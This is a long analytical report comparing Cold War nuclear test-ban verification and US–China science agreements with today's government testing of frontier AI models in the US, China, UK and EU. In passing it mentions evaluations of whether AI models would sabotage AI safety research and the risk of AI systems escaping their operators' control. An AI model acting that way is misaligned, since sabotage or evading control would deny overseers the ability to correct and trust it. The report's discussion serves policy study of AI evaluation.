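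On a broad reading, the protocol excludes AI altogether. Lan wrote in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review (*Sino-U.S. Tech Pact Renewed*, 2024) that it excluded "the work on" technologies such as AI, which would include testing. *Renewed US-China science pact advances cooperation, despite tech wars*, from the University of Technology Sydney, describes an "explicit exclusion" of AI, quantum computing and cybersecurity. If that is right, a cyber test like Zero Energy would be excluded as both AI and cybersecurity. There is also a practical argument for this reading, which is that testing and development overlap. Testers who work out how to get more ability out of a model learn something its developer would like to know.

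The narrow reading fits the department's sentence better, but the broad one is more likely to prevail. An agency that wanted to compare AI tests with a Chinese body would have to pass two reviews, and an official who wanted to block the proposal could cite the word "critical" without settling what "development" means. The restriction to government agencies would also be a problem, because companies own the most capable models. But the reviewers answer to the president. If he wanted joint testing, the wording would probably not prevent it, and he could also arrange it outside the agreement.

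### The agreement since 2025

The renewed agreement has had little support in Washington. Marco Rubio, who had openly opposed renewal as a senator, became Secretary of State in January 2025, which put him in charge of the department's reviews. The department's science cooperation office closed that July. CSIS judged in mid-2025 that cooperation between the two governments was "highly constrained" and unlikely to recover soon. Export controls were spreading to more fields, and new guidance barred scientists with National Institutes of Health grants from passing any of the money to foreign partners.

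*Shifting tech landscape* (2026), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, argues that scientific contact with the United States was continuing in May 2026. Its examples include a seminar on science teaching in Fujian, an exchange on AI between Yale and Renmin University students, and gatherings of young engineers in Hong Kong. It names no new project between government agencies, the only bodies the agreement now covers. Two months later, China Daily's *US urged to end research cooperation curbs* (2026) included a call for Washington to lift its restrictions.

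When the two presidents met in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold official talks on AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) does not mention the science agreement among the summit's results. The two governments created new arrangements for AI instead of using that 47-year-old framework.

Britain has continued to hold its own joint commission meetings with China. The UK government's *Joint statement from the 11th UK and China Joint Commission Meeting* (2025) records a meeting in Beijing in November 2025, co-chaired by a minister from each country.

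### The Soviet precedent

The United States had earlier signed a science agreement with a declared rival, the Soviet Union, on 24 May 1972, during President Nixon's visit to Moscow. By 1974 the two countries had eleven agreements on subjects including space, health, energy and the environment. An American Apollo spacecraft docked with a Soviet Soyuz in July 1975 under the space agreement, which the two countries had signed on the same day as the science agreement.

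That flight is probably the closest any of these agreements came to what AI testing would need. Rockets were as sensitive then as AI is now, because the same technology carried nuclear warheads. Yet each side gave the other written safety assessments of its own spacecraft. Soviet engineers explained to NASA how the crew of Soyuz 11 had died in 1971. When another Soyuz launch failed in April 1975, three months before the joint flight, Moscow told the Americans within days. The Soviet Union was normally very secretive about such failures, but it made an exception because each country's mistakes could now endanger the other's astronauts, and because NASA could have called off a mission that both leaders wanted.

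Cooperation under the agreements fell sharply after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979. The Carter administration put off high-level meetings and let joint projects run down, but it did not cancel the agreements. The US National Academy of Sciences suspended its joint symposia with the Soviet academy in early 1980, after Moscow sent the physicist Andrei Sakharov into internal exile, though individual scientists continued to travel between the two academies. After the Polish government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan refused to renew the agreements on science and technology, energy and space, and all three expired in 1982. The agreements on health, the environment and agriculture remained in force, with little activity.

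One space project, Cospas-Sarsat, also survived. The United States, the Soviet Union, Canada and France agreed in 1979 to build this satellite system, which picks up signals from emergency beacons on ships and aircraft. The Soviet Union launched its first satellite for the system in June 1982, a month after the space agreement expired, and by September the system had helped rescue the survivors of a plane crash in Canada. The four countries had to agree on how beacons should transmit, and rescuers in one country had to act on alerts from another country's satellites. They could do this without revealing much about their satellites, and no country gained anything by withholding a distress call.

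### Europe and China, the United States and Russia

The European Union signed a science agreement with China in 1998. It is unclear whether that agreement is still formally in force, but the joint research continues. *China, EU pushing ahead on joint research despite trade tensions* (Dang, 2026), relying on a Chinese state-linked publication, reports that the two sides have renewed their funding up to 2027. The EU pays its share from Horizon Europe, its main research programme. The work focuses on food, agriculture, climate change and biodiversity, and AI is not among the listed subjects. The EU and China have thus ended up with much the same list of safe topics as the United States and China, without a dramatic renegotiation.

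The United States and Russia replaced the Soviet-era arrangements with a new science agreement in 1993. In June 2022, four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the White House told federal agencies to wind down research with institutions linked to the Russian government. The main exception was the International Space Station, where the Russian and American sections depend on each other, so neither country could easily leave.

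### How far the agreements went, field by field

In health, weather and the earth sciences, the US–China agreement reached the second of the five levels (exchanged methods) and sometimes the third. The folic acid study produced comparable results because American and Chinese researchers counted the same defects in the same way in both regions. Flu surveillance also needs results that laboratories in other countries can use, but the missing strains show how easily one side could stop sharing.

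Apollo–Soyuz and Cospas-Sarsat reached the fourth level, where the parties accept each other's results, but each did so for a single narrow purpose. The Soviet warnings about failed launches resembled the fifth level, a duty to notify, though they depended on one planned mission. None of the science agreements obliges the parties to warn each other of accidents in general.

No agreement between rivals on AI safety testing has reached even the first level, shared terms. The most promising place to start would be the old subject of standards and metrology, since the American partner in the 1979 protocol is the institute that now houses CAISI. Its staff could in principle compare definitions and scoring rules with a Chinese counterpart without handling a model. They would still need the State Department's approval, and the agreement expires in August 2029 unless both governments extend it again.

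## How did rival states come to agree on how to measure nuclear tests?

Between 1958 and 1996, American, Soviet and other scientists worked out how to detect an underground nuclear explosion in another country and how to estimate its yield, the energy it releases. The scientists measured yield in kilotons, each equal to the energy of a thousand tons of chemical explosive. Their governments wanted to limit nuclear testing, but neither side would accept a limit that the other could secretly break. The effort is probably the fullest case of rival states agreeing on a test method, but it went badly for most of the first thirty years.

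### The 1958 experts' conference

At first, the United States wanted a working control system before it signed anything, while the Soviet Union wanted to ban nuclear weapons and discuss controls later. In April 1958, President Eisenhower proposed that scientists settle the technical questions in advance so that a political agreement could take effect quickly. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had argued that experts could not solve political problems, but he accepted the proposal a month later.

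The mandate was supposed to be purely technical. According to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (1998), the US Secretary of State promised the American scientists "complete authority" and expected them to need no political guidance. Yet the US government chose delegates who reflected its own divisions over a test ban. The physicist Ernest Lawrence opposed a ban, Robert Bacher moderately favoured one, and the chairman, James Fisk, was neutral.

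Scientists from four Western and four Eastern countries met in Geneva from 1 July to 20 August. They compared ways of detecting explosions through sound, radio signals, radioactive debris and seismic waves, the vibrations that earthquakes and explosions send through the ground. Underground explosions were the hardest to detect, because only seismic waves reveal them at a distance and earthquakes produce similar waves. The experts also had measurements from only one underground nuclear explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier.

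The experts nevertheless concluded that a "workable and effective control system" was technically feasible. According to N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report*, it would need 160 to 170 control posts on land and about ten on ships. CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban* records that they expected this network, with help from ordinary seismic stations, to identify at least 90% of five-kiloton seismic disturbances. Each year, 20 to 100 earthquakes on the continents would still look like five-kiloton explosions, and inspectors would have to visit their sites.

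Diplomats began negotiating a treaty on 31 October 1958. That month the United States completed a series of 37 tests, called Hardtack II, and five of its underground explosions produced strong seismic signals. The data convinced American seismologists that small explosions were much harder to detect and identify than the experts had thought. Soviet diplomats refused to consider the data until November 1959, when they sent their scientists to a second technical meeting.

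### The same data, two formulas

The scientists at the 1959 meeting argued about almost everything. Soviet experts rejected readings from the standard American seismograph because it did not match the instrument specified in 1958, although no existing instrument did, including their own. American physicists presented a theory that setting off an explosion in a large underground cavity would muffle it. They calculated that the seismic signal could shrink by a factor of up to 300, enough to hide a 300-kiloton explosion. One Soviet expert replied that the cavity would have essentially no effect, and another thought it might strengthen the signal. In 1966 an American explosion in a salt cavity in Mississippi confirmed the basic idea, though the signal shrank by a factor of only about 70.

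They also disagreed about which data to use. The Soviet seismologist Yurii Riznichenko wanted to exclude two Californian stations with unusually low readings, along with all readings taken 1,100 to 2,500 kilometres from an explosion. The Americans insisted on keeping everything. For a single 22-kiloton test, the Americans calculated an average seismic magnitude of 4.8 and the Soviets 5.1. Magnitude (M) measures the strength of the seismic signal on a logarithmic scale. From five explosions, the two delegations derived different formulas connecting it to yield (Y, in kilotons):

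- American: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

The formulas agree at about 45 kilotons but differ for smaller explosions, where a country would be most likely to cheat on a total ban. For a one-kiloton explosion, the American formula gives a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet one 4.2. Weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones, so this gap greatly changed the size of the monitoring job, and each formula supported the position of the government whose scientists had written it. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a one-kiloton explosion. The 1958 experts had estimated 10,000, and the Soviets finally settled on 3,000.

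Barth found no evidence that either government had told its scientists to distort the data. Hans Bethe, who supported a test ban, and Albert Latter, who opposed one, both defended the muffling theory because they thought the physics was right. Still, every scientist's position matched his nationality. Barth attributed this to uncertain data, which allowed several honest interpretations, and to the delegates' mistrust of each other's motives.

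In 1958 the delegates agreed on some shared terms, the lowest of the five levels, but in 1959 they could not agree on which magnitude scale to use. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 did not ban underground testing. Lloyd Berkner, whose 1950 report had recommended sending scientists to embassies, chaired the Panel on Seismic Improvement, which looked for ways to improve the Geneva system without adding staffed posts. The panel also called for basic research. By 1970 the US government had spent about $450 million on the resulting programme, which set up 125 standardised seismic stations in more than 60 countries.

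### The Group of Scientific Experts

The next attempt was slower and more modest. On 22 July 1976 the main multilateral disarmament conference in Geneva, acting on a Swedish proposal, created the Group of Scientific Experts to study how countries could cooperate to detect and identify seismic events. There was no treaty to monitor yet. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* (2022), by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, describes the group's work. All three worked at NORSAR, the Norwegian seismological centre, and Ringdal was the group's scientific secretary for all twenty years.

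By March 1978 the group had a basic design. More than fifty observatories would report to international data centres, which would combine their readings. Each observatory would routinely send a few numbers about each signal, such as its arrival time and strength, and would send the full recording only if another country asked for it. The group then tested and revised this design in three technical trials.

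| Trial | Participants | What they exchanged | What they learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 1984 | 75 stations in 37 countries, with data centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia | Basic readings only | Equipment and procedures needed more standardisation |
| April–June 1991 | 60 stations in 34 countries, with a fourth centre in Canberra | Basic readings and full recordings | One data centre would work better than four |
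| 1995–2000 | 60 countries by the end, with 43 primary and 90 auxiliary stations | Continuous data from the primary stations, sent to one centre | The whole system could run every day |

The move to full recordings depended on politics as well as technology. Moscow offered to exchange them in August 1986, the year after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. For the third trial, the Arlington centre had about 50 staff and cost the United States an estimated $30 million a year.

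The trials were useful once governments were ready to negotiate. When the conference began work on a complete test ban in 1994, it told the negotiators to take the group's work into account, according to the Acronym Institute. The United Nations adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. The United States later gave the Arlington centre's software to the treaty's new organisation in Vienna. The organisation's network detected all six North Korean nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. The treaty has never entered into force, because 44 named countries must ratify it first and some have not.

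Of the five levels, the group reached exchanged methods and comparable results. It did not reach the fourth, acceptance of each other's results, and the treaty's drafters did not try to. The Vienna organisation sends its members data and analysis, but each government decides for itself whether an event was a nuclear test. This probably made the system easier for rivals to join, because no country had to accept another's verdict.

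### How a legal Soviet test could look three times too big

While the group was designing its network, the United States and the Soviet Union were arguing about a treaty they had already signed. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 prohibited underground weapons tests above 150 kilotons. Both governments said from 1976 that they were keeping to the limit, but the US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990. The treaty also required the two sides to exchange geological data and the yields of a few past tests, so that each could calibrate its measurements. Because this exchange was due only on ratification, American seismologists had to estimate Soviet yields without that data.

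They used a formula of the same kind as in 1959:

m = a + b log Y

Here m is the magnitude calculated from P waves, the fast compression waves that travel through the body of the Earth, and Y is again the yield in kilotons. The constant a is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion, and b is the rate at which magnitude rises with yield. Seismologists find both constants from explosions of known yield.

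The difficulty is that a and b depend on the ground. Nevada, where the United States held its tests, lies in a geologically young and active region, and the hot rock beneath it absorbs much of the energy of P waves. The main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on old, stable rock that transmits them well. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give the constants that earlier researchers had worked out for the two sites:

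- Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y
- Semipalatinsk: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

If the Soviet Union had tested a 150-kiloton bomb, the largest the treaty allowed, the Semipalatinsk formula would give a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176 = 6.082, where 2.176 is the logarithm of 150. An American analyst who put that magnitude into the Nevada formula would get log Y = (6.082 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81 = 2.669, or a yield of about 467 kilotons, more than three times the limit.

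The solution is to subtract a correction from the Soviet magnitude before using the Nevada formula. An error of just 0.1 magnitude units in this correction changes the estimated yield by about a third.

| Correction to the Soviet magnitude | Yield assigned to a 150-kiloton explosion |
|---|---|
| None | 467 kilotons |
| 0.2 | 264 kilotons |
| 0.4 | 150 kilotons |

The US government chose the 0.2 correction in 1977. *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) says that the evidence at the time already pointed to at least 0.40 for Semipalatinsk. It also says that the government never explained its choice, which became the basis for the Reagan administration's claims that Moscow was breaking the treaty. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) referred to "Soviet violations of the terms of the TTBT" as established fact. According to the Geophysical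 Institute's *Nuclear Test Detection*, those who accused Moscow of cheating put the yields at between 260 and 800 kilotons. With the official correction, a legal 150-kiloton explosion would have measured almost exactly 260 kilotons.

Seismologists could check the correction without Soviet help. An explosion also produces slow surface waves, which the hot rock under Nevada hardly affects. Evernden and Marsh compared P waves with surface waves for 33 Soviet explosions. With the Nevada formula, the P waves gave yields three to four times larger than the surface waves did. A correction of about 0.45 removed the gap for Semipalatinsk, and a separate method based on P-wave travel times gave the same figure.

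Even with a correction of 0.45, the five largest recent tests had estimated yields of 155 to 195 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh suspected small errors in the formulas, because testing at 175 kilotons instead of 150 would have brought no technical advantage. Their argument is reasonable, but seismology alone could not rule out slight breaches, only the explosions of several hundred kilotons on which the serious accusations depended.

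Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a test ban misrepresented the uncertainties of seismic monitoring and then treated them as a fatal flaw. That may well be true of some opponents, but it is hard to prove that the error was deliberate. The seismograms behind the accusation were genuine, and the error came from a correction that was too small.

The Soviets had also missed a chance to clear this up. In 1960 their delegates reported that a 660-ton chemical explosion in Kyrgyzstan had produced as strong a signal as five kilotons would have in Nevada. Latter refused to believe this because they gave no supporting details. Khalturin and colleagues point out that the result makes sense now that seismologists understand how the two regions differ. It looked like propaganda but was an early clue to the problem, and the raw data might have persuaded Latter.

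### American instruments in Kazakhstan

On 28 May 1986, without a commission from any government, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to build three seismic stations around each country's main test site. NRDC scientist Thomas Cochran thought of the exchange, and Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice president of the academy, helped arrange it. American foundations provided most of the US side's funding. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) put the group's first-year cost at $2.4 million.

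The Soviet leadership backed the agreement in *On building seismic stations* (1986), a resolution dated 9 July. American researchers set up the first station in Kazakhstan the same day. The Reagan administration, however, would let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed sites near Nevada only if they also watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, the American method for measuring yield on site. The Soviets replied that seismologists were the wrong delegation for that. NRDC chose the American sites without them.

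At first the stations measured background noise and how seismic waves travel through Kazakhstan. The Soviet Union had stopped testing in August 1985, so there were no Soviet explosions to record. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) explained that measuring how little energy the Kazakh rock absorbed would bear directly on the argument about yields.

In September 1987 the American and Soviet scientists set off three chemical explosions of known size. Khalturin and colleagues list two of 9 tons, with magnitudes of about 3.1, and one of 20 tons, with a magnitude of only 2.7. The largest charge produced the weakest signal because it blew out, so part of its energy escaped instead of shaking the ground. A seismologist who didn't know this would have badly underestimated its size.

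In August 1986 the US House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year. NRDC gave its project some of the credit, because several moderate members had taken the stations as a sign that Moscow's attitude to verification was changing. Congress dropped the measure that autumn. The Russian researchers Amramina and Pilipenko go further than NRDC in *Советско-американский проект*, arguing that the project helped restart the official negotiations.

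Seismologists had found the error behind the cheating charge in the 1970s, so the scientific case against it did not depend on the stations. The stations' main effect was political, because they showed that Moscow would let Americans place instruments around its most important test site. An unofficial group could find out whether Moscow would agree without committing either government. Scientists at the Pugwash meetings had discussed such ideas for decades, but NRDC installed the equipment.

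### The 1988 Joint Verification Experiment

Two years later the governments themselves agreed to measure each other's explosions. In the Joint Verification Experiment, Soviet scientists took instruments to Nevada for a test on 17 August 1988, and Americans did the same at Semipalatinsk on 14 September.

The American team used CORRTEX. Engineers lower a cable into a hole near the nuclear device. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and electronic equipment records how quickly the cable shortens. As the physicist Lamb explains, a larger yield makes the shock wave travel faster at first. Because the measurement is taken near the device, it does not depend on what lies between the test site and a distant seismograph. But the method is intrusive, because foreign specialists have to work beside a nuclear weapon test.

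The experiment gave seismologists a Soviet explosion that Americans had measured on site. *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations* (Sykes and Ekstrom, 1989) put the yield at 113 kilotons using seismic waves alone, close to the on-site measurement. *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion* (Priestley, Walter and colleagues, 1990) put it at 118 kilotons using waves that travel through the Earth's crust and a Nevada formula with no correction for Kazakhstan. The formula worked because these waves stay above the hot rock that weakens P waves under Nevada.

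Yield estimates from a single station could still be far off. At one Norwegian site, the Soviet explosion registered a P-wave magnitude of 6.9 and the American one 5.1, although their yields were similar. That gap is several times the average difference between the test sites, which is why seismologists combine readings from many stations to estimate a yield.

According to Ringdal and colleagues, the experiment ended the controversy over yields. In 1990 the two governments adopted new verification rules for the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which gave each side the right to measure the other's larger tests on site. This reached the third level, comparable results, and a limited form of the fifth, because each government now had to announce its larger tests and admit foreign specialists. The treaty entered into force in December 1990, after the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test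 on 24 October.

### The US–China laboratory exchanges

China joined this work later. Its experts attended the Geneva group, and in September 1986 some of them visited NORSAR's stations for the first time. In 1994 American and Chinese nuclear laboratories began a direct exchange programme on arms control. Their work included protecting and accounting for nuclear material, and in 1998 they demonstrated equipment for this in Beijing.

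The programme ended the following year. In May 1999 a committee of the US House of Representatives, chaired by Christopher Cox, published a report that accused China of stealing the designs of American nuclear warheads and of using scientific visits to gather information. Scholars including Wolfgang Panofsky, a member of the American delegation in 1959, disputed much of the report's reasoning. Also in May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and Beijing suspended its arms control talks with Washington. Both governments had reasons to end the programme, and it is hard to say whose reasons mattered more.

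The laboratories reached the second level, exchanging methods, on only a few subjects. Their exchange ended because the US government no longer trusted the contact itself, not because of a dispute over a measurement. The Geneva group was less exposed to this danger because it had dozens of members, worked mainly with earthquake data, and did not need weapons designers to visit each other. Chinese scientists continued to take part in the test ban organisation in Vienna after 1999.

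### Does the comparison with AI hold?

The largest difference between nuclear and AI testing is that yield is a physical quantity. Even in the worst arguments of 1959, both delegations meant the same thing by a kiloton. AI testers have no equivalent quantity. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, called the science of AI evaluation "still nascent" and noted that companies did not always define their danger thresholds well. A model's success rate on a simulated network is like a seismic magnitude in that testers can repeat and compare the measurement. But governments want to know how much harm the model could do in the real world, and no one has agreed on a formula for converting the success rate into an estimate of that harm.

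AI testers could therefore repeat the Nevada error in a new form. If American testers developed their prompts and tools on American models, then used them unchanged on a Chinese one, the Chinese model might score poorly because the tools did not suit it. The test would then understate a rival's capabilities, whereas the Nevada formula overstated them. Either error could lead to a false accusation or false confidence.

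Seismic waves also cross borders, so one country can record another's nuclear tests without its consent. Norwegian instruments recorded Soviet explosions from about 4,000 kilometres away, and the United States could study Soviet tests for decades while Moscow told it almost nothing. An unreleased AI model emits no such signal. Foreign testers can examine a model once its developer has published it or sold access to it, but before then they need the developer's consent. Testing an unreleased model is therefore closer to the on-site measurements of 1988, which the superpowers accepted only after thirty years of argument, than to ordinary seismology.

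Another problem is that AI developers replace their models within months. The rock under Semipalatinsk barely changes, so a formula for the site stays useful. In *Magnitude-yield relation for Soviet Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*, Peacock (2026) was still refining a formula for Soviet explosions decades after they took place. If a group testing AI took seven years between its first and second trials, as the Geneva experts did, none of the models from the first would still matter by the second. The group would have to agree on a way to recalibrate quickly, because any set of constants would soon be out of date.

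AI testers have one advantage over the seismologists, who could not repeat a nuclear explosion exactly and in 1958 had only Rainier to work from. Two laboratories can run identical copies of an AI model hundreds of times, changing one setting at a time, to find out why their scores differ. They only need a model that both are allowed to hold, such as one whose developer has published its files. This would do for AI tests what the shared explosions of 1987 and 1988 did for seismology, at a tiny fraction of the cost.

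The institutional lessons probably transfer to AI safety testing better than the technical ones, because they don't depend on the physics of explosions. The Geneva group made progress by running trials before there was a treaty to argue over, and it left every government free to judge the results. The lesson of Latter's reply in 1960 is that a rival will have trouble believing a surprising result that comes without data.

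The 1958 conference is also a warning. Its experts wrote their conclusions with data from only one underground test, and the Soviet delegation then defended the text almost as if it were legally binding. When new data arrived a few months later and the Americans revised their conclusions, as scientists should, they seemed to be going back on an agreement. New evidence about AI arrives much faster than it did about nuclear tests. Any agreement on testing AI models would therefore need fixed dates for revising the methods, so that neither side could treat a revision as bad faith.

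## How do the United States, China and others test advanced AI now?

Governments that test AI differ in who runs the tests, which dangers they look for and how much they publish. The United States itself has two systems, one fairly public and one secret. Seismologists had a more uniform starting point when they wanted to align their methods, because their stations all did much the same job.

CAISI, the testing body within the Commerce Department, does the US government's public testing of advanced AI. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, it has more expertise in testing frontier models, the most capable of their time, than any other part of the government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have all voluntarily agreed to let it evaluate their models, but it can't block a release. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's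 new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations. The pause must have been short or had exceptions, because CAISI published an evaluation of a Chinese model on 23 July.

The secret work follows from *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It requires the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they share the model with other trusted partners. The order rules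 out compulsory licensing. The director of CAISI's parent institute advises on the design of the process but is not among the officials whom the NSA director must consult about the threshold.

Officials finished the detailed framework in August but kept it secret, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported a month later. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued and obtained 132 pages of records, but they revealed little, according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). The administration later refused to hand over key documents, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. A foreign government therefore knows that the United States tests for dangerous cyber abilities, but not which tasks it uses or what results would concern US officials.

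It is also debatable how voluntary the arrangement is. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes it as "voluntary in form" but with mandatory implications. Asia Society notes that the Commerce Department has already used export control law to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, so companies know the government has stronger tools if they refuse.

The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons, runs an older, smaller programme that is classified. Since April 2024 it has tested Anthropic's models to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon.

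### Testing in China

China has no single body that does what CAISI or UK AISI does. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025, describes itself as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes. But *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that its main job was to represent China in international discussions and that it did not test models itself. CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions centred on Tsinghua University, so the government did not have to choose one over the others. Its leaders say the government supports it, and Singer and colleagues find this credible, but the exact relationship is unclear.

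Several of its members do test models, including Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. Some of their tests look for outputs that would harm China's national image. Others resemble Western safety tests, for example by checking whether a model would give advice on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues could not always establish how good the tests were.

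Shanghai AI Laboratory has also written a framework for extreme risks with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. According to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, the framework requires tests for such risks before release. The laboratory has no power over other companies, so the requirement binds only developers who adopt it.

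Some of the government's own documents come from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, which published the first AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024. The third version followed on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports that it updates the classification of AI risks and recommends technical and administrative measures against them. These recommendations are weaker than Chinese law, which requires companies to assess public chatbots before launch, though mostly for content.

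### Britain and the European Union

UK AISI tests models before and after release, with developers' voluntary cooperation, and publishes more detail than most. The index of its work lists tests of hacking, chemistry and biology, persuasion, and whether models would sabotage AI safety research.

The European Union's AI Act places special legal obligations on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a code of practice describes how they can comply. According to NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the code requires evaluations to have internal validity (the result reflects the model and not a fault in the test), external validity (the result holds outside test conditions) and reproducibility (another team could obtain the same result). If developers in several countries documented their tests this way, outsiders could compare them much more easily.

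| System | Who tests | Must developers take part? | What can outsiders see? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, public | CAISI | No | Selected reports |
| US, classified | NSA and other security agencies | No | Very little |
| China | Several institutes, and companies themselves | Yes for content; apparently not for extreme risks | Frameworks and some research |
| UK | UK AISI | No | Detailed reports on selected models |
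| EU | Mainly developers | Yes, for the most capable models | The rules, but not always the results |

### Where the lists of risks overlap

The GCSP article argues that governments everywhere are converging on four dangers: cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, and AI systems that their operators can't control. This is partly true. Asia Society points out that the Chinese framework explicitly covers misuse of AI in the nuclear, biological and chemical fields. In September a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson spoke of strengthening safeguards to stop AI from "getting out of control". UK AISI has worked on all four dangers.

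But the two governments agree on headings more than on what falls under them. The American order of June covers only cyber abilities, so it would not apply to a model that could design a pathogen but not hack a bank. Agreement on manipulation is harder still, because the governments disagree about which political influence is harmful. Chinese testers check for politically unwelcome outputs, while American testers count the removal of such outputs as a defect, so the same refusal to answer could help a model in a Chinese test and count against it in an American one. CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, found heavy censorship in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish or Arabic.

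The governments also define "frontier" models differently. The GCSP article finds a rough consensus on models whose training took about 10²⁶ calculations or more. It says that South Korean law, TC260 and a draft bill in the US Congress all use a figure near this. The American order now in force uses cyber ability instead, and its threshold is secret. The amount of computing is easy to count but only loosely related to danger, which depends more on abilities that are hard to measure. If Washington and Beijing both promised to test all frontier models, they could mean different models.

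### Who knows how to test, and who decides

In the United States and China, most of the people who know how to test AI lack the authority to act on the results. Asia Society calls this the "expertise-authority gap". It argues that this gap, as well as mistrust, is an obstacle to cooperation, because even when both leaders want to cooperate, they may lack agencies that can carry out their agreements.

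On the American side, CAISI knows how to test AI but has no authority. The Office of the National Cyber Director, in the White House, helped draft the June order and wants to lead on frontier models, but its usual work is network defence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has a leading role in the talks with China, but his staff is small and his department has little experience with AI. The NSA has legal authority and technical skill. However, Asia Society argues that interpreting test results and spotting new abilities takes regular contact with the leading companies, which only CAISI has. As an intelligence agency, the NSA is also an unlikely participant in early talks with a rival.

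In China, the internet regulator, the ministries for industry, science, foreign affairs and state security, and the armed forces all have some claim to overseeing advanced AI, but none is clearly responsible for judging whether a frontier model is dangerous.

CAISI and CnAISDA would be the obvious pair for a technical discussion. CAISI could explain its tests but could not make promises for the United States, and CnAISDA would have to bring in its members to explain theirs. CAISI is also an awkward partner because it publishes assessments of Chinese companies, which American politicians then use. The two countries' security agencies would have the authority to make commitments but could show each other very little.

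Asia Society may put too much weight on how agencies are organised, since a president can quickly settle a dispute between them. Trump settled part of this one in June, but he gave the key decision to an agency that works in secret. That may have narrowed the gap within the United States while making it harder to bridge with other countries.

### The network of AI safety institutes

Ten friendly governments have cooperated further, founding the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. The founders were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. A year later, in San Diego, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement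 and evaluations driven forward*. The new name omits the word "safety", as do the new names of the British and American institutes.

No Chinese body belongs to the network. China says the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, although Singer and colleagues see the creation of CnAISDA as a sign that China will also discuss the subject in other forums.

The United States has stayed in the international network on AI measurement through the change of government. In February 2026 NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announced a first list of agreed practices and open questions. The network completed its first full guidance document at its July meeting in Seoul. The document covers only automated tests, in which software grades a model's answers.

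Its most useful passage, on comparability, says testers should always grade answers with the same criteria and grading software. Whether they should also give every model the same prompts and settings depends on what they want to learn. To find out which model does best with a particular prompt, they must keep that prompt fixed, but to find out the most a model can do, they should adapt the prompt to the model. Two institutes could both follow this guidance and still publish different scores, but each would have recorded what it changed and why.

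The network's guidance leaves out the harder subjects: how to interpret results, and how to test safeguards, what models tend to do, and AI agents, which plan and carry out long tasks with tools. So it would not help much with a cyber range like Zero Energy, or with deciding when a score is alarming. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network will turn to agents next. Canada's AI safety institute has separately argued for "selective disclosure", in which testers publish their purpose and method but hold back dangerous details, such as test questions on biological weapons.

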